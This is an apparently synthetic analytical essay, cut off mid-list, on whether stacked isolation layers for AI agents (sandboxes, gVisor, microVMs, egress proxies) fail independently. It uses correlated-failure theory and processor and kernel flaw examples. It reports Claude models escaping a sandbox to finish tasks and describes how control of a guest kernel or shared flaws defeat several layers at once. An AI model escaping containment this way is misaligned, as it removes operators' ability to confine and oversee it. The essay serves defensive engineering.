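# Do nested isolation layers fail independently when the adversary is an adaptive agent?

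## What isolation layers are and why their protection is expected to multiply

Computers often run programs that nobody has vetted, such as code from the internet or a stranger's job on a rented server. Operators usually enclose such a program in an isolation layer, a boundary that limits what the program can access. Containers, virtual machines and network filters are all isolation layers, and operators often nest them, so that code must pass the inner boundary before it reaches the outer one.

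AI agents have made isolation more pressing. An agent is an AI model that runs commands, edits files and installs software to complete a task. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats every agent as untrusted because hostile text can redirect it and because it may install malware by mistake. Asking a person to approve each action works poorly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Isolation boundaries also fail, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incident reviews in which agents got out of processes, containers and virtual machines. So operators stack several boundaries, and the usual argument for doing so is that the chances of failure multiply.

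### Following one program outward

When an agent runs a script it has written, the script must make a system call to open a file or send data. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, devices and permissions. Most isolation layers sit between the script and the kernel of the host, the real machine. Each layer depends on some trusted component and stops protecting if that component is faulty.

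The innermost layer is often a process sandbox, a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to one program. In Claude Code's version, the program may read files, may write only inside the project's folder, and has no network access by default. The sandbox adds little overhead, and Anthropic found that it cut permission requests by 84%. But its protection depends on the whole kernel being secure. The developers of gVisor, an open-source isolation system, point out that the program still makes system calls to the same kernel that enforces the rules, so a single call could compromise the host.

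A container is a weaker barrier than it looks. Code inside it has its own files and process list, but the host's kernel still answers its system calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, concludes that one kernel flaw is therefore enough for an escape, meaning that code inside the layer reaches something the layer was supposed to protect. *Tracekit Box* (2026) adds that when many containers share a machine, a kernel bug affects all of them.

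gVisor's answer is a userspace kernel: a program that plays the kernel's part for the enclosed code, while the host treats it as an ordinary application. It reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a language that rules out the largest class of security flaws in ordinary kernels, and it passes none of the script's calls through. When the script asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in a private table and the host plays no part. Some requests do need the host, and for those gVisor makes a restricted set of calls of its own. gVisor's *Security Model* presents these as the two halves of the design: intercept what the program asks for, then shrink what the interceptor itself can ask for. The result is a smaller attack surface, which is all the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach from a given position. What remains to be trusted is gVisor's code, a small part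 of the host kernel, and the processor.

A virtual machine (VM) gives its guest system a complete kernel of its own. A hypervisor separates the guest from the host, and code can leave the VM only through certain events that hand control to the hypervisor. The isolation therefore depends on the hypervisor, the virtual devices it offers the guest, and the processor features that keep guest and host apart. A microVM drops most of the optional features to leave less code to attack. Firecracker, the microVM software that *Tracekit Box* uses, starts in a few hundred milliseconds or less, which is fast enough to give every job its own machine. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which describes the company's product for AI agents, states that the agent has administrator rights inside its microVM and that Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

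Code that escapes from gVisor or a hypervisor usually ends up in an ordinary host process and can access the host kernel with that process's permissions. The host kernel is the last software layer above the hardware. As a second line of defence, gVisor's developers restrict the process with the same filters that make up a process sandbox.

The last layer is a network egress control, which limits the outside addresses or services the enclosed code can contact. Docker sends all outgoing TCP connections, the ordinary kind for web traffic, through a proxy, a program on the host that checks each connection against a policy. Because the proxy runs outside the VM, an attacker who takes over the guest does not automatically control the proxy. An egress control relies on that proxy and, less obviously, on every service on the permitted list.

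Few stacks contain all of these layers. Anthropic runs code from its chat service in a gVisor container on separate infrastructure and built its desktop product Cowork around a full VM.

### The multiplication argument

Call p₁ the chance that an attack gets through the first layer, p₂ the chance that it gets through the second, and so on up to pₙ. The joint failure probability P, the chance that every layer fails against the same attack, is then

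P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three layers fail independently, each one time in ten, then all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one time in a thousand. To get the same figure from a single layer, engineers would have to make it a hundred times more reliable, which is much harder than adding two more mediocre layers.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the example by comparing one safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten that each fail one time in ten. The single safeguard leaves a risk of 0.01. The ten leave a risk of 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, the risk is 0.1 and nine of the safeguards add no protection. The two results for the ten safeguards differ by a factor of a billion, even though each safeguard is equally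 reliable in both cases.

A layer also lowers the product only if it can stop the attack in question. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example with illustrative figures in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Three checks on an AI assistant stop 60%, 70% and 50% of one kind of malicious request, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. None of the three looks at permissions, so a request for a document that the user has no right to see passes them all, and each contributes a factor of one. A fourth check, on access rights, by itself reduces the share of these requests that get through to 2%.

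Isolation layers have to be counted separately for each route an agent could take. Docker lists five for its agent product: hypervisor, network, a separate container engine, workspace and credentials. These mostly guard different routes, so an agent usually doesn't have to get through all five. For example, if the user gives the agent write access to a project folder, no boundary separates the agent's edits from the host's copy of those files, however strong the hypervisor is.

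### Where the argument comes from

The general principle is defence in depth, which is best developed in nuclear engineering. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) takes its definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which calls for multiple independent and redundant layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The commission's 1980 fire rules apply this principle by requiring plants to prevent fires, detect and put out those that start, and ensure that the reactor can still shut down safely if a fire is not put out. The commission does not take the independence of layers for granted, and its guidance on changes to licensed plants tells engineers to check that a change neither weakens the independence of barriers nor creates a new way for several to fail together.

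A 1961 accident shows how one event can defeat several safety layers. According to Ee and colleagues, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Ee and colleagues tell the story as a warning against relying on a handful of layers, but it is at least as good a warning against measuring protection by counting them. If each mechanism had failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing those three would have been one in a thousand. But the failures were related, because all three followed from the aircraft breaking up.

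The usual picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990. Each defence is a slice with holes that shift in size and position, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Aviation, medicine and computer security all adopted the model. The US National Security Agency promoted layered defence as a general strategy for computing, and software engineers have since given the term a stricter meaning. gVisor (2020) defines it as each component trusting every other component as little as possible, which is a rule about how to build the layers and doesn't specify how many there should be.

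AI safety research has adopted both the principle of defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe successive safeguards, from training a model to avoid harmful behaviour, through filters on the deployed product and monitoring after release, to society's own capacity to absorb damage. They claim only that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed, and they do not multiply failure probabilities. Dung and Mai do multiply them, and then ask what assumptions this requires. They study methods for making AI models safe, not containers and hypervisors, but one of their conclusions applies directly to isolation layers. A safeguard whose failures are unlike those of the rest can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others fail.

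### Two conditions

For isolation layers the product depends on two conditions, which are easy to run together.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities assumes that the layers share no cause of failure. If a single flaw, wrong setting or event can open two layers, the chance of passing both may be close to the chance of that one cause occurring. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure and use different formulas for it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will behave, warns that defence in depth takes more than duplication, and that safeguards should rest on partly independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted part does not defeat them all.

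gVisor's developers are unusually explicit in claiming independence for their isolation layer. They write that an attacker who wants to break out would have to exploit both gVisor's kernel and the host's Linux kernel, and that the two share no code. This is a real advantage, but the claim is only about code, and they acknowledge in the same documentation that gVisor does not prevent leaks through the processor, which enclosed programs use directly.

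Anthropic's Cowork shows how much the estimated protection can depend on which mechanisms are counted as independent. Its VM has six main isolation mechanisms, four enforced by the guest's kernel and two by components outside it. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails one time in ten. Multiplying all six gives a one-in-a-million chance that they all fail. But an agent that takes control of the guest's kernel disables four mechanisms at once. If the chance of taking over that kernel is also one in ten, only three factors remain, the kernel and the two outer mechanisms, and the chance of total failure is one in a thousand. Anthropic's engineers do not treat all six as independent; they deliberately keep the four inner mechanisms minimal and rely mainly on the outer two.

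The formula assumes that *the attacker gains nothing at one layer that helps at the next*. Nested layers make this assumption hard to meet, because getting through the inner layer always changes the attacker's position. That alone does not invalidate the formula, provided p₂ is the probability that the outer layer fails against code that already controls everything inside it. Docker's engineers reason this way when they give the agent administrator rights and count only the hypervisor as a barrier. A p₂ based on how the outer layer performs with well-behaved programs will be too low.

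An attacker who gets through the inner layer may also find things there that help them get past the outer one. A password left inside the inner layer may open the outer one even if the outer one has no flaw. An attacker who has learned which software the host runs, or which addresses the filter lets through, can also skip attempts that would have failed. By default, Docker keeps the values of access keys out of the VM, and the host's proxy adds them to outgoing requests. *Tracekit Box* leaves a placeholder in the VM, and its proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved destinations.

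Either condition can fail while the other holds. The Goldsboro bomb faced no attacker, so nobody carried anything from one safety mechanism to the next, yet three of them still failed together. Conversely, two kernels written by different teams with no shared code protect only as well as one if the key to the outer system is stored in a file on the inner one.

### Random faults and searching opponents

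Much of the theory of layered protection comes from the study of accidents, where faults are random rather than aimed at a weakness. In Reason's model, the holes in the layers drift and an accident happens only when they line up, so accidents are rare if alignment is rare. Each layer's failure probability p is then a frequency that someone could in principle measure by watching for long enough.

An attacker searches for flaws that line up across layers. A flaw that appears once in ten million ordinary operations hardly affects reliability, but an attacker who knows which operation exposes it can perform that operation deliberately. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore little evidence that a layer will withstand attack. Against an attacker, p has to be the probability that this particular attacker, with a given amount of skill and time, gets through the layer. That probability is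 not fixed for each layer, because it rises with the attacker's ability, and a more capable attacker can raise it for several layers at once.

An adaptive agent is an attacker that changes its next attempt based on what earlier attempts revealed. An AI model working on an ordinary assignment can fit that description without being hostile. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

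Repeated attempts make a breach more likely even if the layers stay independent. The three layers from before are fully independent and have a joint failure probability of one in a thousand. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and starts from scratch each time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts it is about 63%.

Attacks on the safeguards of AI models also succeed more often with repeated attempts, though these safeguards are not isolation layers. For prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. Anthropic reports that on a test from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition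 alone could account for that increase, since 100 independent tries at 0.1% would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time, more than the attackers managed. Persistence helped the attackers, but we can't tell from these figures how much they learned from failing. The successes may cluster in a few weak scenarios, with a hundred tries against a strong one gaining very little.

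## How the chance of joint failure is calculated when layers are not independent

When the failures of two layers are related, the chance that both fail depends on how much their failures overlap as well as on each layer's failure rate. Reliability researchers have measured this overlap and built models to explain it, mostly for programs that fail by accident. Much of their arithmetic also applies to failures caused by attackers.

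### Correlation between two layers

Suppose many attacks each meet the same two layers, and we record a 1 for each layer that fails and a 0 for each that holds. The correlation between the two layers' results is called φ (phi). It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if one layer tends to hold when the other fails.

The covariance of the two columns is P − p₁p₂, the amount by which joint failures exceed the simple product. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives φ, and the standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(p(1−p)). Rearranged, this becomes

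P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The formula is exact for any two layers that face the same inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies it to stacks of filters around language models. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and φ = 0.5, they fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if the layers were independent, gives 1%.

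The same correlation raises the chance of joint failure by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. With φ at 0.1, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1.9% of the time, about twice the product of their failure rates. Two layers that each fail 1% of the time fail together 0.11% of the time, eleven times the product, and for two 0.1% layers the factor is about a hundred. So a small correlation can cancel most of the benefit you would expect from multiplying the failure rates of reliable layers.

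Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that even when φ is positive, the second layer helps whenever it stops anything that the first lets through. In the 5.5% example, it removes nearly half of the risk that remains after the first layer.

φ is awkward to compare between pairs, because it can reach 1 only if both layers fail equally often. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, who measures φ for checks on the actions of AI agents, gives its ceiling as √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate. If one layer fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, φ cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value P is 1%, so every attack that beats the stronger layer also beats the weaker one, which adds nothing. A φ of 0.30 between two equal layers would be a much milder problem.

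φ is also not enough to calculate the chance that three layers all fail. If each layer fails 10% of the time and every pair has φ = 0.5, each pair fails together 5.5% of the time, but the chance that all three fail can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. The pairwise figures don't measure how often the third layer fails against attacks that beat the first two.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

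Engineers once had a strong commercial reason to hope that φ is close to zero for separately built software. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and a voter selects the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three ordinary programs can be more reliable than one very expensive one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made them cheap to write.

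Nested isolation layers need no voter because only one layer has to hold. But their reliability, like that of designs with a voter, depends on how often separately built software fails on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. All worked from the same specification, which earlier researchers had used and debugged, and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several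 million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

Some pairs failed together far more often than that tenfold excess suggests. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and each time a particular California program failed too. If the two had failed independently, we would expect 0.3 joint failures. The pair's φ is 0.59, the highest possible value for two programs with those failure rates.

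For nested layers, the most useful figure is how often an average pair fails together, which can be calculated from the published counts. An average program failed in about 700 of a million cases, and an average pair failed together in about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of more than fifty. But multiplying the individual failure rates gives only about 0.4 joint failures in a million, which overstates the protection by a factor of about 36. With three programs, the average falls to about one joint failure in a million, while multiplication gives fewer than one in a billion.

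Voting among three of these programs improved reliability by an order of magnitude on average, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all of them appeared at both universities. The students had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at a computer's limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

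The result drew years of criticism, nearly all of it from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming instead of a disciplined process, that the program was too small to allow much variety, and that better testing would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

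In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates, and that they had found no evidence that the group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough to show independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA programmers also had less room to differ, because their much longer specification dictated many of the algorithms. A NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, replicated Knight and Leveson's result: 20 programs from four universities also failed the test of independence. Its development method was close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

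The complaint about inexperience is stronger. Twenty-one of the 27 students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. But professionals have not clearly done better. Littlewood and colleagues cite a system that industrial programmers built to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. If the two had failed independently, the second would have masked nearly all of them.

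### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separating development teams is not enough to make their programs fail independently. If some inputs are harder than others, the probability that the programs fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even if the teams have no influence on each other.

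Imagine all the programs that people might write for a given job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on x, which measures how difficult x is. A randomly chosen program given a random input fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now choose two programs separately. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure probability is E[θ²]. And since the variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])²,

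E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities. Variance is never negative, so the probability that both programs fail is at least this product, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

To apply this to isolation layers, let x be an attack and θ(x) the chance that a given layer fails against it. Suppose one attack in ten is strong and beats any given layer 90% of the time, while each of the others beats a given layer one time in 90.

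| | Share of attacks | One layer fails | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Weak attacks | 90% | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Prediction from multiplying | | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each layer in this example fails 10% of the time. If the layers were independent, three would fail together 0.1% of the time. Because they are not, two fail together 8.1% of the time and three fail together 7.3% of the time. Ten such layers would all fail together 3.5% of the time.

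φ between any two of these layers is 0.79, even if they share no component or flaw. This is because strong attacks make up only 10% of all attacks but 90% of those that beat the first layer. The second layer therefore faces a much harder set of attacks than the first did, and fails against 81% of them. Littlewood and colleagues give a general formula for the chance that the next layer fails once one has failed, which is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

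Low average difficulty does not prevent excess joint failures, because the excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures, the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail, and an average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it takes seventeen versions.

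Adding versions to a voting system can do harm, because a larger group of programs is more likely to produce a wrong majority on an input that defeats more than half of all programs. By contrast, adding a nested layer in this model never makes joint failure more likely, though it may barely reduce it.

In practice nobody knows θ, because estimating it would take a large number of separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot claim a failure rate of one in a million by combining two versions that each fail one time in a thousand. They have to test the combination. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in a million, they would need about 4.6 million. Hardly anyone can run that many tests, which is much of the reason people multiply the rates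 instead.

### Attacker skill as a common cause

The same algebra applies when the difficulty comes from the attacker rather than the input. Let x be the attacker and θ(x) the chance that this attacker gets through a given layer. The table then describes a population in which one attacker in ten is an expert who usually wins and the other nine are novices who rarely do. The layers fail together because the same people get through all of them. Buying each layer from a different supplier wouldn't remove this correlation, because it comes from the attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed accordingly treat the adversary as the common cause acting on a stack of safeguards.

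Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the correct result within each group. An expert gets through two of these layers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and a novice with probability one in 8,100. Multiplication gives the wrong result only for the mixture of the two groups, where the 10% failure rate is an average that describes neither. An operator with reason to expect a capable attacker should use that attacker's success rate for every layer, not the average.

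φ can also mislead here. If every attacker were an expert, θ would be constant, φ would be zero and the layers would be perfectly independent, yet two of them would still fail together 81% of the time. Independence guarantees that the failure rates multiply. It doesn't make them small.

Skill also complicates the testing of nested layers. Suppose an operator tests the outer layer against people who already control everything inside it, and the testers have the same mix as the table, one expert to nine novices. The outer layer will fail 10% of the time. Real attackers must first beat the inner layer, so nine in ten of those who reach the outer layer are experts, and against this group it fails 81% of the time. The test understates the failure rate because most of the testers are less skilled than the attackers who get that far, even though they start from the same position.

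*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulates attacks on a computer network and defines the attacker's capability as the fraction of all the software's vulnerabilities that the attacker can exploit. Assuming that different implementations have independent vulnerabilities led to an overestimate of the effort the attacker would need. For a given capability, greater software diversity improved security only as long as there were some vulnerabilities the attacker could not exploit. The simulations show what follows from their assumptions, not how large the effect is in real networks.

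### Designs that fail on different attacks

Eckhardt and Lee drew all versions from one population, so an input that is hard for one version is hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. If two teams must use different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, then each method has its own difficulty function. Two versions still fail independently on any particular input, with joint probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and the average over all inputs is

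P = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. This happens when the attacks that are hard for one layer to stop are easy for the other, and the two layers then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. Layer A fails against 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and layer B fails against 1% of the first and 19% of the second. Each layer fails 10% of the time overall. Against either kind, both layers fail together with probability 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or about one time in 500. If the layers failed independently overall, they would fail together 1% of the time, about five times as often.

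Differences in how two layers are built help only if they change which attacks get through. Knight and Leveson considered their 27 programs very different in structure, algorithms and length, yet the programs still failed together far more often than independence would predict. Estimates of the covariance for diverse software have sometimes been much larger than the product of the individual failure probabilities. The model shows that two layers can fail together less often than independent layers would, but it gives little reason to expect this by default.

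### The beta factor

Difficulty functions explain why failures coincide, but engineers can rarely quantify them. They usually use a simpler method, the beta factor, which Yang calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. The research centre at City St George's in London traces the method to early work on redundant hardware, well before anyone applied such ideas to software. β is the probability that, when one component fails, it fails from a shared cause that makes the others fail too. Engineers treat the remaining failures as independent.

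For two layers that each fail with probability p, this gives

P ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities. For two equally reliable layers that rarely fail, β and φ are nearly equal; here φ is 0.099.

Adding layers cannot reduce the chance of joint failure below βp. A third layer lowers it from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and more layers would leave it there. Keeping two layers and halving β lowers it to 0.0006. An operator who already has two decent layers therefore gains more by removing a shared cause of failure than by adding a third layer with the same weakness.

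The beta factor is crude because it assumes that every shared cause is certain to defeat every layer. This assumption fits an event like the bomber's break-up over Goldsboro, which disabled several safety mechanisms at once. It fits attacker skill less well, since an expert may still fail at one layer, and in the table each further layer reduces the risk a little. The β that engineers estimate from accidents will also be too low for an attacker who knows about the shared cause and targets it, for whom β may be close to 1.

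### From accidents to attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that such probabilities are meaningful even when failures are deliberate, which many security engineers doubt. They note that software engineers used to make a similar objection about bugs. A bug is deterministic, in that the same input under the same conditions always triggers it, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Similarly, an attacker acts on purpose, but the defender doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. Probability is a way to reason under that uncertainty. In security it will often have to express a degree of belief, because many of the events that matter happen only once.

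Some reliability engineering methods have to change when failures come from attacks. After intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so later break-ins are not fresh samples of the same process. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest the time to the first successful intrusion as a simple measure. But time is a less useful measure for attacks than for accidents, since a year without intrusions may only mean that nobody seriously tried. Littlewood and Strigini compare redundant designs under attack by how much additional effort each requires of the attacker.

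Their main example is the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, any one of which could in principle keep the service going. Fires, floods and hardware faults at separate sites are close to independent, so the chance of losing all 13 servers to them is negligible. Attacking all the buildings would take almost 13 times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who can commandeer other people's computers for a massive network attack may be able to overwhelm all the servers about as easily as one.

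The comparison also varies for an attacker who wants to take control of the servers unnoticed. If each of N servers has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all takes N times the effort of guessing one. If they all contain the same defect, breaking into the rest takes little extra effort after the first. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole group's behavior, extra servers only give the attacker more places to start. The same hardware can therefore have a φ near zero for one threat and near one for another, so a single correlation figure for "the stack" is of little use unless it is tied to a specific threat.

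Even in the favourable case, layers give less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. If an attacker can break layers one at a time and keep the progress already made, breaking three equally hard layers takes three times the effort of breaking one. Information revealed by failed attempts can reduce that effort further.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each category of attack. They work this out for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch for hostile activity, which fail jointly when both miss an attack. Within a narrow category, difficulty varies less, so the covariance shrinks and multiplying the layers' failure rates becomes more reasonable. The category rates also give an upper limit on joint failure without assuming independence, because two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails. Layers A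 and B each fail 10% of the time overall, and from those rates an operator can conclude only that they fail together at most 10% of the time. For each kind of attack, one layer fails 19% of the time and the other 1%, so the separate rates lower the limit to 1%.

Measuring by category also guards against changes in the mix of attacks, which attackers control. In the example with strong and weak attacks, attackers who use only the strong ones raise the joint failure rate of two layers from 8.1% to 81%. They gain nothing by switching against layers A and B, because the joint failure rate is 0.19% for both kinds of attack.

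## What several layers share: hardware, kernels, settings and assumptions

The beta factor combines all shared causes of failure into a single number. For isolation layers, we can name most of these causes. Layers on one machine run on the same processor and often rely on the same kernel, and the same few people usually configure and update them.

### The processor

Every layer on a machine, from the process sandbox to the hypervisor, relies on the processor to keep each program's memory separate from the others'. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that weakened this separation. To save time, processors start work before determining whether the program needs it or has permission for it, and discard the results if it doesn't. The flaws arise because the discarded work leaves traces in parts of the chip that programs share.

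Meltdown worked on most operating systems of the time and could read the kernel's memory at about 500 kilobytes per second. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) concludes that Meltdown "effectively broke any form of process isolation".

At the time, operating systems mapped the memory of the kernel and of every running program into each process, and relied on the processor to block access. Containers, which share the host's kernel, lost this protection too.

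Related flaws also cross the boundary around a virtual machine. Linux's developers now sort their defences by the boundary that each flaw crosses. *Attack Vector Controls*, a page of the kernel's documentation, lists five: from a program to the kernel, from one program to another, from a guest to its host, from one guest to another, and between threads on the same processor core. *Kernel Hardening*, a thread on the Whonix operating system's forum, reproduces an early draft of the developers' table, which marks at least four flaws as crossing all of the first four boundaries and Meltdown as crossing only one. On an unpatched processor with one of those four flaws, a program in a container inside a VM could read data from outside both the container and the VM, and crossing the second boundary would take little extra effort.

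New flaws have kept appearing. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), a paper on testing isolation boundaries for such leaks, cites examples from 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Linux's developers add defences against new flaws to the same set of controls. These defences slow the machine down, and the documentation encourages administrators to switch off the ones for boundaries that don't matter to them. That is sensible for many machines, but a single start-up option can then remove a boundary's protection against multiple known flaws.

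Building the layers from different software doesn't help much here. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) mentions two experiments on current isolation software. Weissman and colleagues tried processor attacks of this kind on two versions of Firecracker. Dipta and colleagues used the same sort of processor signal to fingerprint activity inside five systems with very different designs: Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and two that rely on the processor's own protection features.

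These flaws leak data but don't by themselves give an attacker control of the host, and the attacker still has to get the data past the network filter. The damage also depends on what else is in memory. A server that runs jobs for many customers holds their secrets, whereas a machine that runs one operator's agents and stores no keys has little worth stealing.

### The kernel that enforces the rules

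An agent in control of the guest's kernel disables four of the six isolation mechanisms in Anthropic's Cowork. An operator can work this out without an experiment, for Cowork or any other stack, by listing which component enforces each rule.

Cowork's VM has also been a single point of failure in ordinary operation. In the first version, the program that runs the agent was inside the VM with the code the agent wrote, so any fault during VM startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved that program to the host and left only code execution inside. The company considers the loss of security minimal, because the VM still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Anthropic also moved local connectors to the host. These small programs link the agent to tools such as databases on the user's computer, and the VM's six mechanisms don't confine them there.

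One layer can also disable another. Companies evaluating Cowork noticed that their endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for signs of intrusion, couldn't monitor activity inside the VM, because the hypervisor separates guest and host in both directions. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Multiplying the failure rates of the VM and the detection software would therefore overstate the protection, since the software can't observe the agent inside the VM.

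The host's kernel runs below the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. They found 11 in the five isolation engines they studied (the programs that do the isolating, such as Firecracker or gVisor). The comparison exaggerates the danger because much of the kernel is out of a sandboxed program's reach. How much depends heavily on the type of layer.

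Andronchik and Lokhmakov give three recent kernel flaws as examples. All three affect containers directly, but they affect a microVM only through the guest kernel its operator chose, and mostly don't affect gVisor.

This is evidence that layers of different types fail on different attacks, but the three microVM products in the study ran Linux guests on a Linux host. The guest and host kernels were different versions, but they share much of their code, so the same bug may be in both. An attacker who used such a bug to take over the guest would still need to get through the hypervisor, but would then face a host kernel with a weakness they already knew.

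The public record of flaws may also understate how often second lines of defence fail. *The Linux Kernel threat model* classes a bug that does harm only after some other breach as a weakness, not a vulnerability. Nor does it count the failure of one of the kernel's extra self-protection measures as a vulnerability on its own. This rule is reasonable for deciding what deserves an urgent fix, but p₂, the chance that an outer layer fails against code that has already beaten the inner one, depends on these bugs.

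### One setting that removed four layers

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study is the most detailed comparison of which layers AI sandboxes actually enable. They examined five products that run AI-written code, all on one Linux server with default settings. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox use microVMs, built on Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and libkrun respectively. Daytona uses ordinary containers, and the fifth product is gVisor.

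They then looked for seven standard Linux protections around each engine:

- a filter on system calls
- AppArmor, a system of access rules
- SELinux, an alternative to AppArmor
- user namespaces, which can turn an administrator inside the sandbox into an ordinary user outside it
- the removal of administrator powers
- a ban on gaining new privileges
- a limit on the number of processes

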